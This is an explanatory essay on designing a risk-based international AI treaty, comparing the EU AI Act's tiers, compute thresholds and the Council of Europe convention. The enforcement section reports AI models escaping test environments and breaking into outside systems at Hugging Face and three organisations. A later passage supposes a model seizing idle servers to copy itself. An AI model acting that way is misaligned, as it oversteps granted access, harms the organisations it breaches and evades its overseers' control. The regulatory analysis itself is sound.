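# A binding international AI treaty based on risk: the arguments, and the nuclear and aviation precedents

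## What a risk-based treaty on AI would be

A risk-based treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) would be a written agreement between states that sets duties based on the danger posed by an AI system or a particular use of it. Harmless systems would carry few or no duties, while more dangerous ones would carry heavier duties, such as testing before release or notifying other governments. The treaty might ban a few kinds. Each class with its own fixed set of duties is called a risk tier. Some domestic AI laws already have tiers, as do older treaties on nuclear material and chemicals.

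The usual argument for adding a treaty to national law is that AI models cross borders more easily than regulators' powers do. Companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest general-purpose models (models, like those behind chatbots, that can handle a wide range of tasks), but the risks affect every country, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Most governments cannot license or tax the firms whose models their citizens use. In July 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, raised the possibility of a new global body for AI. The Elders, a group of former politicians, and Pope Francis went further and called for a binding treaty. In *International law and advanced AI*, a post for the research organisation Institute for Law & AI, Baker (2024) noted that those calling for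 a treaty had not explained in detail what it would control.

### How a treaty comes to bind

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out the rules for making treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, whatever its name. Agreements called conventions, protocols or pacts can all be treaties.

In most large treaties, signature alone does not bind a state to the treaty's obligations. A state that signs subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but it can end that duty by making clear that it will not join. It consents to the obligations themselves by ratifying, which is a separate formal act. Ratification may require a vote in parliament, consultation among ministries, a legal review or new national legislation, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio explained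 in *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). In the United Kingdom, the government must first lay the treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, according to DataGuidance's *CoE Convention on AI* (2024).

A state that ratifies a treaty is not bound by it until the treaty enters into force. Negotiators normally write a condition for this into the text. The one existing treaty that regulates AI, from the Council of Europe (a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union), enters into force about three months after five states have ratified it, including at least three Council members, according to LexBlog. If a treaty has no such condition, every negotiating state must consent before it enters into force.

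Once the treaty is in force, its parties must carry it out in good faith, and as a rule they cannot use their own national law as an excuse for failing to do so. This matters particularly for AI because private companies build nearly all the strongest models. A government that promised inspections of data centres would have to change any statutes that keep inspectors out. States outside the treaty have no obligations under it. A state that stays out, and may gain from the restraint of those inside, is called a holdout.

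When a state joins a treaty, it can make a reservation, a statement that excludes or alters the effect of some provision for itself. If one state reserves against inspection of its military data centres, another party also need not open its own military data centres to that state. Negotiators can rule out reservations in the text, and a reservation that contradicts the treaty's object and purpose is never allowed. If a treaty has only a few parties, and each joined only because the others accepted the whole treaty, every party has to agree to a reservation. A treaty between the few countries that build the most powerful AI would probably fall under that stricter rule.

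States can also make promises through soft law, meaning declarations, principles and codes that they endorse without legal obligation. One example is the Antalya AI Pledge, which Türkiye and the UN's telecommunications agency launched at the November 2026 climate summit. Its stated objectives "create no new obligations", as The Rio Times reported in *Antalya Climate Summit Launches AI Pledge* (2026). Most international texts on AI are soft law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) surveys them and finds only one that is binding, the Council of Europe's convention.

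Soft law does have effects. According to the same survey, a company that publishes reports under the G7's voluntary code for advanced AI creates a record that a court can later read as evidence of due care. The literature review *International AI Institutions* adds that informal norms can take hold while negotiations on a formal treaty are stuck. Critics reply that soft law lacks follow-up. When Canada joined a French-led safety statement in November 2026, the law scholar Florian Martin-Bariteau told Global News that he agreed with everything in the text but expected it to fail because it had no regulator to enforce it (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

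Binding rules can still be imprecise. Among the national rules that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only 22 percent of provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. The careful definitions were mostly in guidance and strategy papers, where they had the least effect, and a treaty could repeat that pattern.

### One detailed treaty, or a framework and protocols

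Negotiators also have to decide how much to settle at once. A single detailed treaty contains the full rules from the start. A framework convention sets general duties, which are binding even when vague, and leaves the details to later agreements, usually called protocols. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, describe the usual parts of a framework convention: objectives for the whole regime, broad commitments such as a duty to "take measures", and standing bodies, above all a regular conference of the parties, that work towards protocols.

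A framework convention would let states agree on something about AI while the technology is still changing and their interests still conflict. States have found multilateral treaties very hard to amend, so a detailed text could lock in one year's understanding of AI for decades. The drawback is that the agreements that add detail can take decades to follow. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement entered into force eleven and twenty-two years after their parent climate convention, and the two main protocols to the biodiversity convention took ten and twenty-one years. The Montreal Protocol on ozone was an exception, entering into force four months after its parent convention.

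The exception suggests that the form alone does not cause the delay. States often choose a framework convention when they already disagree about substance, and that disagreement then slows the protocols too. Villalobos and Maas concede this and propose a hybrid. Their convention would have a wide scope, set specific, checkable duties wherever states already agree, and list protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by set dates. It is unclear whether governments would accept deadlines on subjects they had just declined to settle.

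### Risk as likelihood times severity

In its simplest form, risk is the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity:

risk = likelihood × severity

The Council of Europe's convention requires states to fit their measures to the severity and probability of harm, according to Newsbeast's Greek-language report *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη*.

The formula cannot by itself rank harms of different kinds, as some invented figures show. Suppose a hiring tool sorts 10,000 applicants a year and, with near certainty, wrongly rejects 2 percent of them, or 200 people. Suppose another system has a one in 100 million chance each year of enabling an attack that kills a million people, for an expected toll of 0.01 deaths a year. Deciding which system is riskier requires deciding whether 20,000 wrongful rejections are worse than one death. Measurement can't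 settle that, so people who agree on every number can still rank the two systems differently.

Severity therefore depends on what a state values. A government that puts public order first might class a chatbot's political criticism as a serious harm, while one that puts free speech first might see the harm in filtering that criticism out. Even jurisdictions with much in common draw the categories differently. California's 2025 law on frontier AI attaches duties to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", and neither term has a direct counterpart in the EU's AI Act, according to an earlier comparison reported by Schwab and colleagues. The two laws also differ in scope and purpose, so this is only modest evidence of a clash of values, but it means that a treaty could not simply copy an agreed list of harms.

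Researchers also disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Some expect that future systems may escape human control, possibly with catastrophic results. Others think this alarm distracts from the damage that discriminatory algorithms and deepfakes do today. There is no series of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often they occur.

### Three things a tier can grade

A treaty cannot measure risk directly, so its tiers have to grade something else that stands in for it.

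The most familiar option is to regulate AI by how it is used. The EU's AI Act, the leading example, bans some uses outright, such as social scoring. Baker sees simplicity as the main strength, since states name a harmful use and restrict it. One weakness is that a system can malfunction, or escape its developers' control, while doing something the treaty permits. Another is that enforcement begins only after harm has occurred, because prohibitions in the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied target what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do.

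Tiers can instead follow a model's capability, meaning what it can do, whoever uses it and for whatever purpose. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have adopted frameworks for their own models in which reaching a capability threshold triggers stronger security and limits on deployment, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes. A treaty could attach other duties to the same thresholds. Baker lists protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft, testing before release, notifying other states before training starts, and even getting their approval first. Capability is the closest of the three measures to the danger, but developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained or even released it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives this as the reason governments have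 turned to a cruder measure.

That cruder measure is the inputs to development, above all training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Compute depends on physical chips, and Baker points out that authorities can count, track and withhold them. The EU's Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training takes more than 10^25 operations. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26, but the next administration revoked the order in January 2025. California's law also uses 10^26. Before training a model, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, so duties can start early. They also reach only the few companies that can afford training on that scale.

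*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls compute thresholds pragmatic compromises between what ought to attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure. More compute does not reliably mean more danger, and *Beyond Training* (2026) objects that existing thresholds ignore inference, the computing a model does each time someone uses it. The same paper still accepts compute as a first screen. It seems right for regulators to use compute to choose which models to examine, and then to judge those models by their capabilities.

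The three measures can give very different results for the same system. For example, a developer might train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^25 operations, tests might find no dangerous skill in biology or hacking, and an employer might use the model to screen job applicants.

If the treaty grades uses, and its drafters count fair access to work as a weighty interest, the CV-sorting system goes into a strict tier. The employer might have to test it for bias and let rejected applicants ask for a human review. The same model would carry no duties if a restaurant used it to translate menus. If the treaty grades capability, the model sits in an ordinary tier, since sorting CVs is not a dangerous skill. If later tests showed that it could guide a novice through making a pathogen, it would move to the top tier, including the employer's copy, even though its use in hiring had not changed. If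 the treaty grades compute, the model's tier depends on the threshold the drafters chose. The model is above a threshold of 10^25 operations and below one of 10^26, and in neither case do the developer's duties have anything to do with hiring.

A software firm could build a small program that only ranks CVs, using a tiny fraction of the large model's compute, and that program may be more biased. A scheme that grades uses would still cover it, but the other two would not. Drafters can combine measures, as the EU's Act does with its tiers for uses and separate duties for the largest models.

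### Five questions for any scheme

Schemes that sort a technology by danger, for AI or for anything else, differ mainly in how they answer five questions.

1. What does the scheme grade, and who does the grading? A company that tests its own model, a national regulator and an international inspectorate may reach different results from the same evidence. Companies know their models best and have the most to lose from a strict grade.

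2. Can others check compliance? Verification is the general word for this. The compute rules in the EU and those the United States used to have both relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of confirming them, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A government may put up with that at home, where it can subpoena a company. It is much harder to accept from a rival state.

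3. What does a state gain by joining, or lose by staying out? Because a treaty cannot bind outsiders, it has to attract them. Baker suggests offering members access to the most advanced systems, on the pattern of the nuclear bargain in which states gave up weapons in return for help with peaceful energy, and denying AI chips to those who refuse. A small group of states could agree faster, but the rest may not accept rules they had no part in writing.

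4. How do the tiers change over time? Better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires. If the requirement halved every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 10^25 in a little over three years, and a fixed line would miss it. The European Commission can move the EU's threshold without a full new law, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes. No one can do the same for a treaty unless its parties grant the power in advance.

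5. How much agreement on values does the scheme need? A list of unfair uses needs a great deal. A list of dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, plausibly needs less, and a compute threshold needs almost none until states discuss what duties should follow from crossing it.

A treaty that founds an organisation may leave all five open, because setting up a body is a different task from setting duties for AI. In July 2026 twenty-nine countries signed a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, as Stan (2026) reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*.

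As of December 2026, one treaty that regulates AI itself is open for ratification, the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. In late October, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union. Researchers and campaigners have proposed many stronger treaties, but no global treaty covers frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

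## The European Union's AI Act: risk tiers as law

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the most developed law that sorts AI by risk. Baker takes it as the general model for an international agreement that would control AI by use. The Act is a regulation, a form of EU law that directly binds people and companies in all 27 member states, so no national parliament had to ratify it. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* contrasts this use of binding law with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that most other regulators have issued. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, adopted it in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August of that year.

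The Act defines risk in the usual way, as likelihood combined with severity, but nobody has to calculate it, because lawmakers ranked a list of uses in advance. A company looks up where its system falls. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), covers any "provider" that puts an AI system on the EU market under its own name, wherever the provider is based. It also covers "deployers", the organisations that use AI in their work, if they are in the EU or if the system's output is used there. Foreign companies don't consent to these rules as states consent to a treaty, but they have to follow them to keep their European customers.

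The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, to systems built solely for scientific research, or to testing and development before a product reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. It is therefore no guide to how a treaty might treat military AI.

| Tier | Examples | Main duties | Maximum fine | Duties start |
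|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work | No sale or use | €35 million or 7% of turnover | 2 February 2025; two newer bans, 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses | Hiring, credit scoring, border control | Risk management, good data, records, human oversight | €15 million or 3% | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products | Medical devices, toys, lifts | The same, inside existing product checks | €15 million or 3% | 2 August 2028 |
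| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell users, mark synthetic content | €15 million or 3% | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters, video games | Nothing specific | None | – |
| General-purpose models | The models behind chatbots | Documentation, copyright policy; safety duties for the largest | €15 million or 3% | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

Fines are capped at a fixed sum or a percentage of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the lower figure applies. The cap for misleading the authorities is €7.5 million or 1 percent, according to EdLaw's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

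### Banned practices and European values

Article 5 bans eight practices, according to the 2024 version on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Companies may not sell or use AI that harmfully manipulates people or exploits their age, disability or poverty to do so. The article also bans social scoring, using only someone's personality or profile to predict that they will commit a crime, and scraping images from the internet to build face databases. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. No one may use biometric data to deduce a person's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation. The last ban covers live face recognition by police in public places.

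Most of these bans are conditional. *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025) separates the absolute bans from the relative ones and describes the article's restrictive scope as limited. The ban on social scoring, for example, applies when a system rates people over time by their behaviour or personality and the score leads to bad treatment that is either in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. A housing office could not turn away a tenant over a score built from their social media posts, but a bank can still judge a loan applicant by past repayments. The French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net reads the ban as leaving room for scores confined to one sector, such as the suspicion score that France's family benefits agency gives to claimants.

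The police ban has wider exceptions. Officers may use live face recognition where it is strictly necessary to find a missing person or a trafficking victim, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, or to locate a suspect in certain serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use, although in an emergency the police can start first if they apply within 24 hours. Each member state decides whether to allow these uses and may pass stricter rules. If officers search recorded footage the next day, the system is high-risk and Article 5 does not apply.

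These entries depend on a view of what a state owes the individual. In *Prohibited practices*, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur says the banned practices "inherently violate fundamental rights and Union values". The social scoring ban is based on the view that authorities should not carry judgments about a person from one part of life into another. The face recognition rule is based on the view that people have some claim to anonymity in the street, even when a camera might help the police. A government with other priorities could reject both. Europeans disagreed too. Parliament wanted a near-total ban on live recognition, national governments wanted room for their police to use it, and the exceptions were the compromise.

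Countries need less shared philosophy to agree on the two bans the EU added in 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, prohibits systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Governments that agree on little else already criminalize child abuse material, so a treaty's list of banned uses could plausibly begin there. The new rules also come closer than the older ones to grading what a system can do. A company that sells a general image generator breaks the law if the forbidden output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks reasonable safeguards, even if it never intended that use.

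### High-risk uses

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be, or be part of, a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, as many medical devices do. Or its use may appear in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The annex lists particular uses within each area, so an AI tool is not high-risk merely because a school or bank uses it.

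Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout each system's life, train it on suitable data, keep logs and technical documents, and design it so that people can oversee it. Before sale, the system must also meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity and undergo a conformity assessment, a formal check against all these requirements. Providers carry out this check themselves for most Annex III uses, and outside assessors are involved mainly for biometrics. Deployers have lighter duties, such as assigning competent staff to oversee the system. People can complain to an authority and ask for an explanation when an Annex III system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them.

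Under the Act, a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant danger, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human's assessment. The exception never covers systems that profile people. Providers decide for themselves whether the exception applies, and national market surveillance authorities check afterwards. A provider that uses the exception must document its reasoning, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to the authorities if they ask.

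Below this tier, the duties are mostly about transparency. Companies must tell people when they are talking to a machine and mark synthetic content so that software can detect it. Those who publish deepfakes must disclose them. Minimal-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be the great majority, have no duties of their own. All providers and deployers must support their staff's understanding of AI, but the Omnibus softened this duty so that they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

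### The separate track for general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by intended purpose, which left no obvious place for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT became popular, negotiators added separate rules for these models. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

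A model that crosses the threshold of 10^25 operations is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its capabilities and number of users. A provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by having people attack it, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Compute thus serves as a first screen, as it would under many proposals for a frontier AI treaty.

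### How the lists change

The Commission can change Annex III by a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers that Parliament and the Council have given it. It can add a use only within the eight existing areas, and only if the danger is at least as great as that of uses already on the list. It can also change the compute threshold by delegated act. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act, or six if either asks for an extension, and either can revoke the Commission's power at any time. The Commission must review Annex III and the list of bans every year, but adding a ban or a ninth area requires a new law.

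Even a full law can pass fairly quickly. The Commission's Omnibus proposal of November 2025 did not ban "nudifier" apps. Parliament added the ban during negotiations, as Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) reported, and it has applied since 2 December 2026. The change took about a year, whereas some treaty protocols have needed decades. It was possible because the EU has a parliament and a Council that can outvote a reluctant member government. A treaty would have neither unless states agreed to create similar bodies.

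The same law postponed the most demanding part of the Act, the high-risk rules. They now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the Annex III uses, and on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for products. Lawmakers said the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that should enforce the rules. The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the direct scope of the high-risk rules, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law.

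Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed and do not depend on the standards being ready. But the delay has a lasting effect, because a high-risk system put on the market before the deadline is exempt until its design changes significantly. An employer could buy a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 and use it for years without the high-risk rules applying, as long as the maker did not significantly change its design. Public authorities, however, must make their systems comply by August 2030.

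### The first test of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce risks, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The Omnibus added powers over products such as chatbots when the same company makes both the product and the underlying model. For these, the Commission's AI Office can enter business premises, copy records and impose running penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The right of entry applies only within the EU, and the main American developers do much of their work elsewhere.

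The first major case concerns two of those developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that its Claude model had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests, after a testing partner's configuration error gave it real internet access. The Commission sent each company two requests for information and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was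 assessing the answers.

The case depends on the Act's exemption for testing before a model reaches the market, which leads some lawyers to conclude that the Act cannot apply to these incidents. However, the Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess dangers that arise from the models' development. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* cites a Commission official's view that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as with Hugging Face. If a court rejected that reading, the Act would not cover accidents before release, when some of the most serious dangers of frontier AI could arise. A treaty's drafters could avoid this dispute by naming development as a regulated activity.

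### Whether companies can tell which tier they are in

Risk tiers work only if different people put the same AI system in the same tier. The best-known test of this is *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), by appliedAI, a Munich initiative that helps companies adopt AI. The study examined 106 AI systems used in business functions such as marketing, production and human resources. It classed 18 percent as high-risk and 42 percent as low-risk, but could not determine whether the other 40 percent were high-risk. The high-risk share of the sample could therefore be anywhere from 18 to 58 percent. The European Commission had expected 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the market to be high-risk.

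The study's sample was not representative, and the assessors worked from drafts written before lawmakers had finished the exceptions for minor tasks. In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), Hauer, Krafft and colleagues worked with experts in computing and law to assess AI products and projects in Germany against the 2021 draft. On a strict reading, about 30 percent would have faced regulation, though it was often unclear whether some provisions applied.

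Later evidence suggests that the final text did not solve the problem. The Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for publishing guidelines, with examples, on high-risk classification. The Omnibus then rewrote the definition of "safety component", which determines whether AI inside a product is high-risk. In the Omnibus's preamble, the EU's lawmakers stated that the old wording was not clear enough for providers and risked covering too many systems.

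The new wording may create hard cases of its own. Suppose a lift has an AI system that adjusts its speed to save energy. Systems used solely for performance or efficiency no longer count as safety components unless their failure would endanger people. An engineer who believes the lift's mechanical brakes would catch any error could in good faith put the system in the lower tier, while a more cautious colleague, also in good faith, could put it in the higher one.

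This does not show that the banned tier or the compute threshold is equally unclear. The threshold is a fixed number, 10^25 operations in a training run, although companies can disagree about what to count. The Bundesnetzagentur notes that even the bans need case-by-case assessment. When two companies classify the same system differently, a regulator can correct one of them, but two governments that disagree under a treaty would have no common regulator.

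### The case for grading by risk, and the objections

Supporters of risk-based law argue that most software can do little harm and regulators have few staff, so it makes sense for regulators to focus on systems that decide who gets a job and leave spam filters alone. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), its press release on the Omnibus vote, presented the changes as helping companies while keeping this risk-based approach.

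A second attraction of risk tiers for a treaty is that states could agree on a short list for the top tier and keep their own rules for everything below it. A country with strict views on hiring algorithms would then not need to persuade the others. The EU has not tested this looser design, because the Act was meant to create a single market and largely stops member states from adding their own requirements for systems in the lower tiers. Member states may give workers more protection, but otherwise their most conspicuous freedom to differ is in the top tier, on police use of face recognition.

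The most common complaint about lists is that they go out of date, because AI changes quickly. The 2021 draft missed general-purpose models, and the 2024 law did not explicitly ban nudifier apps. Lawmakers fixed both gaps within a few years. That is a fair reply to the complaint when a legislature can amend the list, but a weaker one for a treaty.

A general-purpose system is harder to classify because it has no single use to put on a list. The Act therefore assigns responsibility according to how the system is used. If an employer turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties of a provider. The Omnibus specifies the help that the original developer must then give, including documentation and technical access for testing. But the developer is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not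 be turned into a high-risk one. The employer might then have to carry out a full risk assessment of a model it did not build and cannot examine closely. The Act's documentation duties for general-purpose models only partly solve this problem.

Civil society groups object that risk-based law weighs rights against business costs. They argue that a person either has a right not to suffer discrimination or does not, and that a scale of risk makes that right a matter of degree. A coalition led by European Digital Rights concluded that the final Act fell short on privacy, equality and the presumption of innocence. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), argue that the Act treats "trustworthy" as if it meant "of acceptable risk", which hides the political choice of how much risk to accept. The postponement gives the objection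 some force, since lawmakers delayed protections for job applicants and benefit claimants partly because of the cost of applying the rules on time.

Defenders can answer that the tiers add to existing rights. Data protection and anti-discrimination law apply to a hiring tool whatever its tier, and courts can enforce them today. An approach without tiers would involve the same trade-off, because an authority with limited staff still has to choose which violations to pursue. Tiers at least make those priorities public, so people can dispute them.

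Others think the Act is too burdensome for what it achieves. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls its demands on high-risk systems excessive and considers the Omnibus mostly cosmetic, a way for Brussels to buy time. Her criticism and that of the rights groups concern the same provisions, and both could be partly right. A tier may place excessive demands on many harmless systems while leaving out some harmful ones. Clearer boundaries would help with both complaints, though they would not settle how strict the duties should be.

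### Countries that have borrowed the tiers

Several countries have adopted laws with risk tiers like the EU's, usually with a different top tier. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts heavier duties on "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, hiring, lending and energy. It also requires companies to label generative AI and sets safety duties for models above a compute threshold, which the government set at 10^26 operations. It bans no uses, and its largest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000.

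Vietnam's National Assembly passed its Law on Artificial Intelligence in December 2025. An earlier draft had four tiers like the EU's, with "unacceptable risk" at the top. The final law has three (high, medium and low) and moves the prohibitions into a separate article. Providers classify their own systems, as in the EU. Some of the prohibitions resemble the EU's, such as those on manipulating people or exploiting vulnerable groups. Another covers fake content that could seriously endanger national security or public order, which gives the state's interests more prominence than Article 5 of the EU Act does.

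Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that follows the EU's structure of banned and high-risk systems. It restricts live face recognition and social scoring by public authorities, and it bans autonomous weapons, which the EU's Act leaves out under its military exemption. It also requires AI companies to pay for copyrighted works used in training.

South Korea, Vietnam and Brazil reused the European method of grading AI by risk more readily than the European list of forbidden uses. South Korea dropped the list, and Vietnam and Brazil rewrote it to fit their own concerns. The sample is small, and none of the three was negotiating with the others, but it suggests that governments may find it easier to agree that AI duties should rise with danger than to agree on which uses are too dangerous to allow.

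## The Council of Europe convention: a binding AI treaty without fixed tiers

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence adopts the principle that duties should rise with danger, but does not list dangerous uses. Each party must match its rules to the severity and probability of harm, while deciding for itself which systems are dangerous and what to do about them. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 and has not yet entered into force.

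### Who negotiated it

The Council of Europe, which has 46 member states, set up a committee in 2019 to study whether an AI treaty was feasible, and a second committee took over in 2022 to draft and negotiate the text, according to its overview of the convention. The second committee was told to write a binding instrument of general principles that would also be "conducive to innovation". The Council's Committee of Ministers, where the member governments sit, adopted the convention on 17 May 2024.

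The ministers opened the talks to the EU and to interested non-European states "sharing the values and aims of the Council of Europe", according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). Eleven states outside the Council took part: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers.

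Neither China, India nor any African state took part, and Russia had lost its seat in 2022, when the Council expelled it over the invasion of Ukraine. Once the treaty is in force, the Committee of Ministers may invite other states to join, but only if every existing party agrees. That requirement makes sense for a treaty meant to keep AI consistent with democracy, but it also makes the convention unlikely ever to bind China, one of the two countries whose companies build most of the strongest models.

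### Grading without tiers

Article 1 of the convention's final text requires measures "graduated and differentiated as may be necessary in view of the severity and probability" of harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Severity and probability make up the usual definition of risk, here limited to three kinds of harm. The treaty has no annex of high-risk uses and no compute threshold. A July 2023 draft, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023), had a separate article headed "Risk-based approach". The negotiators later dropped the heading and moved the wording into Article 1, which sets out the treaty's purpose.

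Parties have wide freedom in how they grade risk. Most of the obligations are to "adopt or maintain" measures, and the drafters included "maintain" so that a state could rely on laws it already had. According to the explanatory report, the measures can also be administrative steps, non-binding guidance, or court rulings. A government may sort AI systems into risk categories by law or leave the assessment to the organisations that build and use them.

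A public employment office might use an AI tool to rank job applicants. In the EU, the tool would fall into the AI Act's high-risk tier and be subject to all of that tier's duties once those rules start. Another party to the convention could rely on its existing law against discrimination, publish guidance on testing such tools and let people complain to an equality body. Both could be complying with the convention, although the same applicant would have quite different protection in each.

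Article 16 sets out the main duty, which is for each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose. These measures must account for a system's context and intended use, and for how severe and likely any harm would be. They must apply repeatedly through the system's life and include monitoring and written records. Where appropriate, they must also consider the views of the people affected and require testing before first use and after major changes.

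The same article contains the convention's closest equivalent to a banned tier. Each party must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The party decides which uses those are, and it can decide that a milder measure is enough. A government could meet the obligation by considering live face recognition by police, concluding that it was compatible with human rights, and continuing to use it. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, bans this use in every member state, with exceptions.

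Other provisions give the parties less discretion. Where an AI system could significantly affect someone's human rights, a party must make sure that the relevant information is recorded, that it is sufficient for people to contest a decision based on the system, and that they can complain to a competent authority. The parties still judge what counts as a significant effect. Each party must also have at least one independent oversight body with the powers and expertise to do its job.

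### The choice over private companies

The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system for a ministry. For all other private activity, which includes nearly everything that AI developers do, a party must only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. When it signs or ratifies, it must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". The explanatory report adds that these measures need not involve new legislation and may be voluntary.

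Three of the 21 signatories had made a declaration by late October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Norway will apply the convention's obligations to private companies, as will the EU, through the AI Act. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures. The remaining signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, can wait until they ratify to make one, so it is not yet clear what the convention would mean for most companies in those countries. A party can also change its declaration at any time.

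### What the convention leaves out

The convention has exemptions for national security, national defence and research. It excludes matters of national defence entirely, in wording the drafters took from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work.

The national security exemption is a little narrower. A party need not apply the convention to AI that protects its national security interests, whether an agency or a private contractor runs the system, but the activity must still respect international law, including human rights law. The convention still covers ordinary policing that does not involve national security, and the civilian uses of systems that also have security uses. It has no procedure for challenging a government that claims the exemption too readily.

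Research and development on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This resembles the AI Act's exemption for work before a product reaches the market, and it raises the same difficulty for frontier AI. If a model under test broke into a hospital's records, this would threaten patients' privacy, and the exemption would plausibly no longer apply. If the model took over a company's idle servers to run more copies of itself, many safety researchers would be more alarmed, but it is much less clear that anyone's human rights would be involved. The parties must still exchange information, "as appropriate", about risks that arise in research, which is perhaps the convention's most useful requirement for governments worried about frontier AI.

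### A conference in place of a court or inspectorate

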